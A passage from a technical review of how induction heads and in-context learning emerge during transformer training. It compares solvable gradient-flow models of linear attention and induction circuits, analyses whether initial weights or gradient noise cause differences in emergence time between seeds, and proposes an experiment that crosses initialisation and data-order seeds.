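This seems to conflict with Trott's finding that the best previous-token head begins to form around step 1,000 in every seed, even at 14M. The findings probably differ because Trott scored attention, while Baherwani and colleagues required the right top prediction on a single prompt, which can come much later. If the digits are in numerical order, a model could also get the answer by counting on from 8. Baherwani and colleagues' results are good evidence that seeds affect when a small model can reliably complete this string, but they don't show that the induction circuit forms at such different times, or that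 it is missing from the failed runs.

Attention seems to be a large part of what the late runs lack. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the failing checkpoint just before it. Patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. The heads they show changed from nearly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns.

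Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in a synthetic task that involves no copying. A one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss falls in a series of jumps, and at each jump the model learns which three input bits determine one of the outputs. Models trained from different initialisation seeds learn the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct input bits, the plateaus between jumps disappeared and the model learned the whole task almost at once, so the model had spent most of the time on those plateaus finding which bits to attend to.

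## What solvable gradient-flow models predict about timing

Experiments on small synthetic tasks show that the wait before a sudden drop in loss can be long, but they don't show what determines its length. For some simplified attention networks, theorists can calculate the wait from the gradient-flow equations. It depends heavily on how many sets of weights are multiplied together.

Most of these networks have a single layer and learn a regression task, so they can't form an induction circuit. One model with two layers does, and the time it takes grows with the square of the context length. But in language models, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed.

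### Linear attention on a regression task

In-context linear regression gives the model N examples of an input x and an output y, followed by a new input whose output it has to predict. Within a sequence, every output is the same linear function of its input, y = w·x. Each sequence has a new random w, so the model has to infer w from the examples instead of memorising it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied this task in a network without the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. The prediction is then a sum over heads:

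$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

Here x_q is the new input, and v_i, k_i and q_i are the value, key and query weights of head *i*. The vector β summarises how outputs vary with inputs in the current context. The name "linear attention" is slightly misleading, because the prediction multiplies three sets of trained weights together, so it is not linear in those weights.

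That product causes the slow start. Suppose there is one head and each input is a single number with variance λ. In a long context, β is close to λw, so the model predicts λvkq·wx_q when the right answer is wx_q. Averaging the squared error over inputs and tasks (with w of variance 1) gives

$$L = \lambda\,(1 - \lambda vkq)^2$$

and under gradient flow the value weight changes at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 kq\,(1 - \lambda vkq)$$

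where the constant τ sets the unit of time. The equations for k and q have the same form. Gradient flow also keeps the differences between v², k² and q² constant, so three weights that start small stay nearly equal in size. If all three are positive, setting k = q = v leaves a single equation:

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2\,(1 - \lambda v^3)$$

Zhang and colleagues reach the same equation for inputs of any dimension, with a small correction for finite context length. Here λ is the variance of the inputs along one of their principal directions. To derive the equation, they assume that during each plateau and the drop after it, one head grows along one principal direction while the other heads barely change. They don't prove this, but the solutions closely match the weights in their simulations.

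### How long the plateau lasts

Suppose v starts at a small value ε. The term in brackets is then close to 1, which leaves

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \lambda^2 v^2$$

Dividing both sides by τv² separates the variables:

$$\frac{dv}{v^2} = \frac{\lambda^2}{\tau}\,dt$$

Integrating from ε at time 0 to v at time *t* gives

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{v} = \frac{\lambda^2 t}{\tau}$$

By the end of the plateau, v is much larger than ε, so 1/v is negligible and the wait is

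$$T \approx \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2\varepsilon}$$

For example, let λ and τ both be 1 and let v start at 0.01. Then v reaches 0.02 after 50 units of time and 0.1 after 90, when the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. About nine units later, the loss has fallen by three-quarters. The equation therefore produces a long plateau and an abrupt drop without any randomness during training.

Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights into a single matrix. In the one-dimensional example, this replaces the product kq with one weight, so only two factors multiply each other. If both have size v, the equation and the wait become

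$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v\,(1 - \lambda v^2), \qquad T \approx \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Near a saddle, the loss usually curves downwards in some direction, so the weights move away at a speed proportional to their distance from the saddle, and that distance grows exponentially. With three factors, the loss surface has no curvature at zero, so the speed is proportional to the square of the distance and escape takes much longer. The toy model that Singh and colleagues built from three vectors has the same kind of saddle.

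Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, simplify the network further by merging the key and query weights and fixing the value weights. Only one factor is left to train, and the equation for the list of trained weights σ is linear:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = b - A\sigma$$

The vector b and matrix A depend only on the training data and the strength of weight decay. Each component of the solution approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate given by an eigenvalue of A. The loss is convex, so it has no saddle point that could hold the weights near their starting point. Small eigenvalues can slow late progress, but they don't produce a plateau followed by a drop.

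Bai and Huang find a fairly sharp transition, but it depends on the number of training tasks rather than training time. With 10-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per context, a model trained on 10 tasks memorises them and gets worse on new ones. With 100 tasks, its test loss falls steadily.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, extend linear attention to many layers. They reduce training to one equation in the case where the inputs vary along differently oriented directions in every context. If they train a single merged matrix from zero, it stays equal to γ times the identity matrix, and

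$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}\left[\Lambda^2\Omega\left(1 - \frac{\gamma\Lambda}{L}\right)^{2L-1}\right]$$

where Λ describes the spread of the inputs, Ω the spread of the tasks and L the number of layers. The right-hand side is already positive at γ = 0, so learning starts at once.

When the weights are trained separately, γ becomes w⁵. The five factors are the key, query and value weights and the input embedding, which counts twice because both the keys and the queries use it. Near zero, dw/dt is proportional to w⁴ if the weights that read in the labels and read out the answer are held at a fixed size. The same integration as before then gives a wait proportional to 1/ε³.

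The table compares the waits when all constants are 1 and every factor starts at the same size.

| Factors trained | Speed near zero | Wait | Starting size 0.01 | Starting size 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (merged key and query, fixed value) | constant | none | none | none |
| Two (merged key and query, trained value) | v | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Three (separate key, query and value) | v² | 1/ε | 100 | 200 |
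| Five (input embedding trained too) | v⁴ | 1/(3ε³) | 330,000 | 2.7 million |

The choice of parameters therefore affects timing strongly, even though these networks solve similar regression tasks. Halving the size of the starting weights lengthens the wait by 15% in a network with two factors, but makes it eight times as long in one with five. Real transformers train their key, query and value weights separately, so theories that merge them probably underestimate how much the starting weights affect timing.

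These waits apply only when the starting weights are very small. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and with the largest, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They note that starting weights in practice often lie between these extremes, where the loss curves look like a mix of plateaus and smooth decline, much like the curves for induction heads in language models.

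*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate key and query weights in linear attention without trained value weights, and finds similar training dynamics when training data are scarce. Counting factors would instead predict a difference, with a saddle at zero only for the separate version. Starting weights that are not very small could hide this difference, although the lack of data may also matter.

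The optimiser is another reason for caution. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A tiny gradient therefore doesn't necessarily produce a tiny step, so Adam may leave these saddles much sooner than gradient flow would.

### One drop or several

When inputs have more than one dimension, how the network is parameterized also affects how many times the loss drops. Zhang and colleagues found that the network with merged key and query weights has only two kinds of fixed point, where the gradient is zero: the saddle at zero and the solution. The loss therefore has one plateau and one drop.

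If the keys and queries are separate vectors, the network has 2^D fixed points for D-dimensional inputs, one for each subset of the principal directions. Starting from small weights, training passes through D + 1 of them, learning the directions from largest variance to smallest. In the main example, the inputs have four dimensions, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss starts at 1 and, for long contexts, plateaus at about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before reaching zero. From the same starting size, a head would take 16 times as long to learn the last direction as the first, because the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance.

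During each pause, the model already performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far. A researcher who dated in-context learning by when the loss crossed a threshold could therefore pick any of the four drops, depending on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues add that the timing of later drops varies more between random starts.

The number of key and query dimensions in an attention head, called its rank, also affects the drops in loss. Real heads have many of these dimensions, which all share the same value weights. Once the value weights have grown to learn one direction, the head's other key and query weights receive larger gradients and learn further directions quickly. With eight-dimensional inputs, the loss had eight clear plateaus at rank 1, four at rank 2 and two at rank 4. A higher rank thus removes many of the later plateaus, but the first head's weights still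 have to grow away from zero.

The contrast between one drop and several also appeared when Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax and trained from six random starts. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) also studied multi-head softmax attention on a regression task, and found that the weights develop a characteristic pattern early and follow very similar paths from different random starts. These experiments suggest that the softmax doesn't change the overall course of training for regression, but they don't test the formulas for the wait before a drop.

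### A two-layer model that forms an induction circuit

Regression uses an average over the whole context, whereas induction requires finding one particular token. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich analysed an induction task. The model sees N item-label pairs, then sees one of the items again and has to produce its label.

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It keeps the softmax but merges the key and query weights, omits the value weights, and appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding them. Every item has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer can learn this relation and use it to match each label to its item.

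The network has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the item and label vectors. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers can describe all the weights throughout training, whatever D is. With D = 64, they replace about 115,000 weights. The proof assumes that all weights start at exactly zero, that training follows the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, rotating all the items and labels together leaves the average gradient unchanged, and only very simple matrices, such as multiples of the identity, stay the same under every rotation.

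In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. They correspond to the three sub-circuits that Singh and colleagues identified: attending back from each label to its item (done by a previous-token head), matching the repeated item to the right label, and copying that label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues trained these three numbers alone, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner. So they observed, without proving, that the other 16 don't matter. They also found the same three patterns in the weights of a more conventional two-layer transformer, but did not prove anything about its timing.

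Their theorem about timing covers only the three-number model. It further assumes that all the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. If a part counts as formed when its number reaches ½, then for large N

$$T_{\text{copy}} = \Theta(N), \qquad T_{\text{match}} = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_{\text{look back}} = \Theta(N^2)$$

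where Θ means that the time grows in proportion to the quantity in brackets, to within constant factors. The parts always form in the order copying, matching, looking back. The whole circuit therefore takes a time proportional to N², and doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long. Simulated emergence times also grew quadratically.

The powers of N arise because the untrained second attention layer averages over everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of that average, so the gradient for copying is proportional to 1/N.

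Matching is harder to learn. The untrained first layer gives each label only a weak signal from its item, again about 1/(2N) of an average. The second layer spreads its attention over about 2N positions, so a small change in its scores moves little attention to the right one. These two small effects multiply, making the gradient proportional to 1/N². Once copying and matching work, the gradient for looking back becomes strong, and this last part forms quickly.

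This wait has a different cause from the plateau in linear attention with trained values. That network would stay at zero if all its weights started there, whereas the induction model can leave zero because copying has a gradient even when attention is untrained. The induction model's wait comes from a weak gradient in a long context, so the formula for the wait doesn't include the initial size of the weights.

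The predicted order may not hold for language models. In the theory, attention to the previous token is learned last, but in the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. Previous-token heads are probably useful for text in other ways, such as predicting the next word from the two words before it, which doesn't help on the synthetic task.

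### Longer contexts slow the theory but not language models

In linear attention, context length hardly affects the wait. Neither 1/(λ²ε) nor ln(1/ε)/λ² depends on the number of examples, N, because extra examples make β more precise without changing its average. For the merged network, Zhang and colleagues give an exact solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions and the starting weights are tiny. With four-dimensional inputs and a starting size of 0.01, increasing the number of examples from 31 to infinity delays the halfway point of learning by 1.5%.

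The induction model, by contrast, conflicts with the language-model results. It predicts that doubling the context length quadruples the wait, while the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts 35% fewer updates. The theory roughly fits the lookup task of Zucchet and colleagues, where the exponent was 2.25 rather than the predicted 2, so the disagreement is mainly between synthetic lookup tasks and real text.

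A likely explanation is that lengthening the context changes more in real text than in the synthetic task. Each synthetic sequence has one question and one place to find the answer, so making it longer only adds distractors. In language modelling, the model predicts every token, so a longer sequence provides more predictions per update and more repeated pairs to learn copying from.

The fitted law makes it possible to separate these two benefits roughly. With B sequences of C tokens per update, the number of updates is proportional to

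$$B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62} = (BC)^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.25}$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the total tokens per update. If that total stays fixed, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by 16% instead of 35%. With the exponents from the runs repeated with three seeds, the reduction is 8%. More than half of the apparent benefit of a longer context may therefore come from more tokens per update, assuming that extra tokens help equally whether they come from longer sequences or more sequences.

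As with batch size, gradient flow can't account for this part, because extra tokens per update reduce gradient noise without changing the average gradient.

Repeated pairs change the average gradient, but a rough calculation suggests that they aren't enough on their own. Suppose the useful gradient at a position with n earlier tokens is proportional to 1/n², as for matching in the theory. A long sequence still contains all the early positions, where there are few distractors. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the average over C positions is roughly proportional to 1/C, and the wait grows in proportion to C instead of C². If the chance of a useful repeat is also proportional to n, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lengthens the wait by about 80%, which is much less than the fourfold increase in the theory but still in the wrong direction.

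The rest of the gap could close if previous-token heads form early for other reasons. The first layer would then give a clear signal, which removes one of the two factors of 1/n. In the same rough calculation, the average gradient no longer depends on context length, and a modest reduction in noise would be enough to make longer contexts faster.

Natural text also tends to repeat words in clusters. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this shortens the effective context, because a word's earlier occurrence is often nearby. They have not tested this idea or whether the quadratic law holds in natural text.

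If this explanation is right, distractors should still do some harm, which should become visible once the benefits of longer contexts run out. There are some signs of this in the language-model runs, where the benefit of longer contexts levelled off and sometimes reversed. A cleaner test would add distractors to the context while holding fixed the number of repeated pairs and the number of tokens per update.

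### What the models say about parameter count

The induction model seems to predict that width has no effect on timing. Its 19 numbers are the same at every width, and the formula for the wait depends on N but not on the width, D. This would agree with Aoyama and colleagues, who found no significant effect of model size.

However, the timing theorem assumes that the three numbers follow the gradient directly. In the full network, each number is repeated along D entries of a weight matrix, and each entry receives only 1/D of the gradient. At the same learning rate and with inputs of length 1, the full network would learn D times more slowly than the theorem implies, though longer input vectors could cancel this effect. The prediction for width depends on how the inputs and learning rate scale with the network, so the agreement with the language-model runs is weak evidence for the theory.

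The effect of the number of heads is similarly ambiguous in the linear-attention models. With separate keys and queries, each small head grows almost independently during a plateau, so extra heads help only by raising the chance that one starts from favourable weights. If the starting size per weight stayed fixed, more heads would therefore tend to bring the first drop forward. But Zhang and colleagues make each head's starting weights smaller as the number of heads increases. Going from 16 heads to 384 makes a typical value weight start about five times smaller, so each head takes longer to grow.

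Increasing the input dimension D can also either shorten or lengthen the wait. In the merged network, the wait is proportional to 1/√D if each input dimension keeps a variance of 1, but to D^1.5 if the total variance stays fixed. Changing D in these models also changes the task, so it isn't a good stand-in for making a language model wider.

In the equation from Bordelon and colleagues, depth has no effect on the start of learning, because the term in brackets equals 1 at γ = 0 for any number of layers. Width and depth determine how far the loss can eventually fall, and each contributes its own term to their scaling law. In this model, size could therefore greatly affect final performance without affecting when learning begins.

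None of these theories predicts the training step at which a language model's in-context learning circuits form. They leave out feed-forward layers, Adam and learning-rate schedules, and the only one in which an induction circuit forms has exactly two heads. It therefore can't predict whether a network with hundreds of heads would form the circuit sooner, although the number of heads is one of the main differences between large and small language models.

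## Whether deterministic models can produce the spread between runs

Random starting weights are enough to make emergence times vary under gradient flow. In the simplest equations for leaving a plateau, the relative spread comes out at roughly 2% to 15%, which is also the range that Aoyama and colleagues measured in language models. But gradient noise can produce the same distribution of times, so the size of the spread can't show which of the two is responsible. (The calculations here are illustrations with round numbers, not published results.)

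### Spread from random starting weights

Let x be the strength of the pattern that will end the plateau, such as a head's preference for the right token. Near many saddles, x grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda x, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here λ is a growth rate, not the input variance. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of growth for a one-layer transformer under gradient flow. The embeddings and output weights grow first, and training then slows near a second saddle where only the query and key weights are still small. The escape from that saddle is exponential because only two small factors multiply each other.

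If the plateau ends when the size of x reaches c, the wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{c}{|x_0|}$$

Suppose x₀ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The logarithm of |x₀| then has a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11, whatever s is. The wait has a standard deviation of 1.11/λ and an average of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{c}{s} + 0.635\right)$$

If c is 1,000 times s, the average wait is 7.5/λ and the relative spread is about 15%. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait without changing its standard deviation, so the relative spread is 21% if c is 100 times s and 8% if c is a million times s.

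The waiting times are skewed toward long waits. About 1% of runs take more than one and a half times the average time to escape, but almost none escape in half the average time, because they would have to start 23 standard deviations from zero.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found a similar shape on the parity task, in which a network must learn whether a few unknown bits of a random string contain an odd or even number of ones. Over a million trials, they saw a long tail of slow runs and no very early successes. A blind search would succeed almost immediately in some runs, because its chance of success is the same at every step.

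When three small factors multiply each other, as in linear attention with separate key, query and value weights, the wait is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the starting size. The relative spread of the wait is then about the same as that of ε, as long as both are small. If ε is the norm (the overall size) of d independent Gaussian weights, its relative spread is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

This is 9% for 64 weights and under 3% for 768. If ε depended on a single Gaussian weight, the middle half of the waits would span a factor of 3.6, and about one run in 20 would take more than ten times as long as the median. The seeds that Aoyama and colleagues compared differed far less than that, so if this kind of saddle causes the wait in language models, many weights must contribute to ε.

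The same averaging can happen in the exponential case. In the equations of Chen and colleagues, the growing pattern is a list of m numbers that all grow at the same rate, where m is the width of the network, and the wait depends on the norm of that list. With m = 64 and c still 1,000 times s, the relative spread is only about 2%.

Deterministic equations can match the measured spread between runs, but this is weak evidence for them. They could have matched a much smaller or somewhat larger spread equally well, because nobody knows how many random weights contribute to the pattern that grows into an induction circuit.

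### A race between heads

A real model has many attention heads, and the first one to develop may set the emergence time. Suppose eight heads start from independent Gaussian values and grow at the same rate, with c again 1,000 times s. The head with the largest starting value escapes first. The average wait falls from 7.5/λ with one head to 6.4/λ with eight, and the relative spread falls from 15% to about 5%. The spread shrinks this much because a single head with a tiny starting value no longer delays the whole run.

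This may be one reason model size has so little effect on when induction heads emerge. In the race, going from the 16 heads of Aoyama and colleagues' 50M model to the 384 of their 350M model would shorten the median wait by only 7%, a difference their regression could easily have missed.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of extra heads. Induction heads in the same model may all rely on one previous-token head, so the times they take to form wouldn't be independent. In initialization schemes like Zhang and colleagues', smaller starting weights per head would also offset some of the benefit.

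Experiments on other tasks also show a limited benefit from size. Barak and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of many widths, from a single neuron up to 3 million. Extra width mainly removed the slowest runs, much as extra heads do in the race. It did not produce the speed-up expected if each neuron were searching at random, in which case a network with ten times as many neurons would succeed about ten times as fast.

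In *Escaping mediocrity*, Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied a network that has to find one hidden direction in its inputs, with weights that start almost at right angles to it. They calculated that, in the limit of many input dimensions, even infinite width reduces the number of training steps by at most a factor of six when the training labels contain no noise, and by a smaller factor when they do.

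### Gradient noise as a shifted start

In ordinary training, each batch also gives x a small random push. If these pushes have strength σ, the equation becomes

$$dx = \lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where dW is one step of a continuous random walk. The solution is

$$x(t) = e^{\lambda t}\left(x_0 + \sigma\int_0^t e^{-\lambda u}\,dW_u\right)$$

The integral soon settles down, because later pushes have less time to grow and so count for less. After that, the term it contributes is a fixed Gaussian number with standard deviation

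$$\nu = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

From then on, the run behaves just like a noiseless run that started from x₀ plus that number.

A model with a Gaussian start of variance s² and noise that adds variance ν² gives the same distribution of waits as a noiseless model whose start has variance s² + ν². A histogram of emergence times therefore can't separate the two explanations, however many runs it includes. Separating them requires runs that vary one source of randomness at a time.

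The early batches matter most. With c 1,000 times s, half of the noise's final variance accumulates in the first 5% of the average wait, and 99% in the first 30%. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that in real networks, extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that changes made later quickly had less effect.

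But Kwok and colleagues measured how much the runs differed in their final weights and internal representations, not in their timing. In the escape equation, runs that start at x₀ and −x₀ end at opposite solutions but leave the plateau at the same moment.

Arnaboldi and colleagues tested the effect of noise on timing by comparing a deterministic equation for their network with one that included noise, and with simulated training. Noise made little difference to the escape time, and they concluded that the deterministic equation was good enough. In the calculation here, noise also has little effect on the average wait, shortening it by only 5% if it contributes as much variance as the random start.

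Noise can still make runs differ. In their simulations, runs from a single shared start scattered around the deterministic curve. Their formulas give the random start a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. At the step size that needs the fewest training examples, the noise variance ν² is also exactly 1/d, so noise and the random start contribute equally. At a tenth of that step size, noise contributes about 5% as much variance as the start.

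### What fixing one seed can show

An obvious test is to fix the initialisation seed, vary the data seed and see how much of the spread remains. But even in this simple model, the answer is easy to misread. If the effective starts of two runs have correlation ρ, their waits have correlation

$$\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho\right)^2$$

Two runs that share x₀ but train on different batches have ρ = s²/(s² + ν²). The table shows how this affects the standard deviation of the wait.

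| Variance from noise, relative to the random start | Spread left with initial weights fixed | Spread left with data order fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 100% |
| Equal | 94% | 94% |
| Ten times as large | 100% | 69% |

When the two contributions are equal, each seed on its own accounts for one-ninth of the variance in timing, and the other seven-ninths depends on how the two seeds combine. Fixing either seed therefore removes only 6% of the spread. The slowest runs have x₀ close to zero, so even weak noise can make their effective starting value much larger.

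If runs with the same initial weights show 94% of the usual spread, data order doesn't necessarily explain nearly all of it, because runs with the same data order but different initial weights might also show 94%. Even weak noise, with only 1% of the variance of the initial weights, leaves 41% of the spread in place.

Final losses in one language-model experiment look like the row with equal contributions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models with each combination of seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation seed varied and 0.0072 when only the data seed varied. Varying either seed alone produced about 90% of the spread seen when both varied.

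Five runs per group are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that the two effects add up. In that case, two equal sources would each produce about 0.0058, which is well within the error. These results also measure final loss rather than emergence time.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a clearer example of seeds acting in combination. Yang and Park trained small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. Across 278 seeds, accuracy on city combinations unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%.

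They then crossed the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's original performance didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. Good performance came from the particular combination of the two. This experiment didn't measure timing either, but answering the timing question requires crossing the seeds in this way.

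### What three seeds can show about batch size

Another test is to reduce the noise by using larger batches. At a context of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured relative spreads of about 7% for batches of 16 sequences, 5% for 128 and 8% for 512.

If noise only shifted each run's emergence time slightly, the spread should be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. It should be 5.7 times smaller at a batch size of 512 than at 16, but the measured spread did not fall at all. With three seeds at each of these batch sizes, measurements would show no fall only about 2% of the time if the true spread fell 5.7-fold.

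This is weaker evidence that starting weights cause the spread than it looks, for two reasons. At a batch size of 512, the checkpoints around the bend are so far apart that errors in dating the bend could have kept the measured spread from falling. Also, even if noise dominates, the escape equation predicts only a small fall, because the standard deviation of the wait is 1.11/λ however weak the noise is. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of 32 only lengthens the wait, which lowers the relative spread from, say, 15% to 12%.

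The runs with a batch size of 16 suggest the opposite. As the context grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the number of tokens per update rose 32-fold and the relative spread fell 7.5-fold, from about 14% to just under 2%. This is close to what the nudging version of noise predicts. But even if the true spread were the same at all six settings, the smallest of the six estimates would be this low about one time in five.

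Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate, so the 7% measured at a batch size of 16 is compatible with a true spread anywhere from 3.5% to 42%. Ten seeds narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, and 30 seeds to between 0.8 and 1.3 times. These figures assume that emergence times are normally distributed. If the times have a long tail of slow runs, as the escape equation predicts, the intervals should be wider.

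### The case that starting weights are enough

The most direct support comes from Barak and colleagues, who trained networks on the parity task several times from each set of initial weights, using different random batches each time. Convergence times were close together for runs with the same initial weights but varied a great deal between sets. Each batch contained new random examples, so this result doesn't depend on repeated data. That makes it a stronger test of noise than the one by Singh and colleagues, who also saw little effect of the data seed but reused their training sequences many times.

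Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network for the same task under gradient flow. The network spends almost all its training time with an error rate close to 50%, then improves quickly. Each weight that matters grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, much as the factors in linear attention do.

Larger batches should make the deterministic account more accurate. Pythia processed 128 times as many tokens per update as a run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If noise and starting weights contributed equally in the smaller run, and the noise variance fell by a factor of 128, starting weights would account for about 99% of the variance in Pythia's timing. This estimate assumes the same learning rate in both runs, but developers often raise it for larger batches, which brings some of the noise back.

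Greater width may reduce the effect of both the random starting values and the random pushes during training. If the growing pattern consists of many numbers, both kinds of randomness average out across them, and the typical emergence time under gradient flow would predict every run well. Neither kind would then easily explain the 10% spread that Aoyama and colleagues' six settings suggest, and errors in dating emergence would become a more likely explanation.

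### The case that noise is needed

Gradient flow ignores data order, so it can't explain any effect of that order. Several studies have found such effects on outcomes other than timing. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initial weights and data order had about equally large effects on how models handled inputs unlike their training data, although neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs.

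*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared how much different kinds of text contributed at each stage of training. In the 160M PolyPythias models, which use separate seeds for data order and initial weights, it found that data order might matter somewhat more.

That comparison has a serious problem. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the models supposed to differ only in their initial weights have the same initial weights and data order as the original Pythia-160M. Yet they end up about as far from it as the models with a different data order. Small differences in hardware arithmetic might be enough to cause this, or the runs may differ in some undocumented way.

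Dahiya and Blondin used the same models to compare accuracy dips, so their "initial weights only" runs don't isolate initial weights either. This problem doesn't affect their runs with a different data order.

Larger language models provide better evidence that initial weights matter, though again not for timing. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. A complete explanation of the spread between runs will probably need to include both initial weights and data order.

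Some optimisers may weaken the influence of initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of different overall sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across these sizes. With Adam, which most language-model developers use, it varied by 4.3 points.

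Under plain gradient descent, larger learning rates and weight decay also helped erase the influence of the initial weights, while larger batches slowed this process. However, Das and colleagues measured accuracy late in training, whereas induction heads form early, perhaps before much of that influence has faded.

Noise also seems necessary to explain why training takes fewer updates with larger batches. One possible mechanism, if Aoyama and colleagues used Adam, is that it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. When that size is mostly noise, quadrupling the batch size halves it, so the same average gradient moves the weights twice as far. The number of updates would then be proportional to the batch size to the power of −0.5, close to the fitted exponents of −0.37 and −0.47.

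This effect would speed up or slow down all runs alike. A theory could therefore have to include noise to predict when induction heads typically emerge, even if starting weights caused all the differences between seeds.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this with small models, such as the 50M model that Aoyama and colleagues used, with a context of 1,024 tokens and batch sizes of 16 and 512. At each batch size, crossing ten initialisation seeds with ten data seeds would give 100 runs. The data seed should change only the order of the sequences, with packing held fixed. The learning rate schedule, measured in updates, should be the same at both batch sizes.

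With this design, researchers could estimate the share of the variance in timing that comes from initial weights alone with a standard error of roughly 0.1, which is enough to distinguish a share of 0.1 from 0.8. To distinguish 0.1 from zero, they would need about 20 seeds of each kind, or 400 runs per batch size.

They should also train about ten of the combinations twice with both seeds unchanged. Any difference within a pair would then come from the hardware or software. The puzzling 160M models show why this check is needed.

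They could date emergence precisely enough by scoring every head about once per 1% of the expected wait, which is every 30 updates at a batch size of 16 and every 8 at 512. Rounding to the nearest measurement would add an error of about 0.3%. They could compute the prefix-matching score during training, without saving the model each time. They should apply the same dating rule to every run and check that a second rule gives similar shares.

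The 200 runs would need a modest amount of compute. If each lasted twice the expected wait, they would process about 95 billion tokens in total, which a processor sustaining 100 trillion operations per second could do in roughly 80 hours, not counting the time for scoring.

Two additions would test the theories more sharply:

- **Near-deterministic runs.** Researchers could train each of the ten sets of initial weights again with very large batches and very small steps, which approximates gradient flow. A deterministic theory should predict which initial weights lead to early emergence in ordinary runs, as well as how widely the times vary.
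- **A late change of data order.** Pairs of runs could share everything for the first 30% of the expected wait and then see different data. If noise acts mainly through the escape from a saddle, both runs in a pair should still emerge at almost the same time.

If initial weights alone account for nearly all of the variance at both batch sizes, gradient flow is enough to explain the differences between runs. If each seed alone accounts for little of the variance and most of it depends on the combination of seeds, noise near a saddle is the more likely explanation.

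Comparing batch sizes would then be a further test. If noise and initial weights contribute equally at a batch size of 16, the share due to initial weights should rise from 11% to about 71% at a batch size of 512 under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. With Adam the rise would probably be smaller, because the effective step size grows with the batch.
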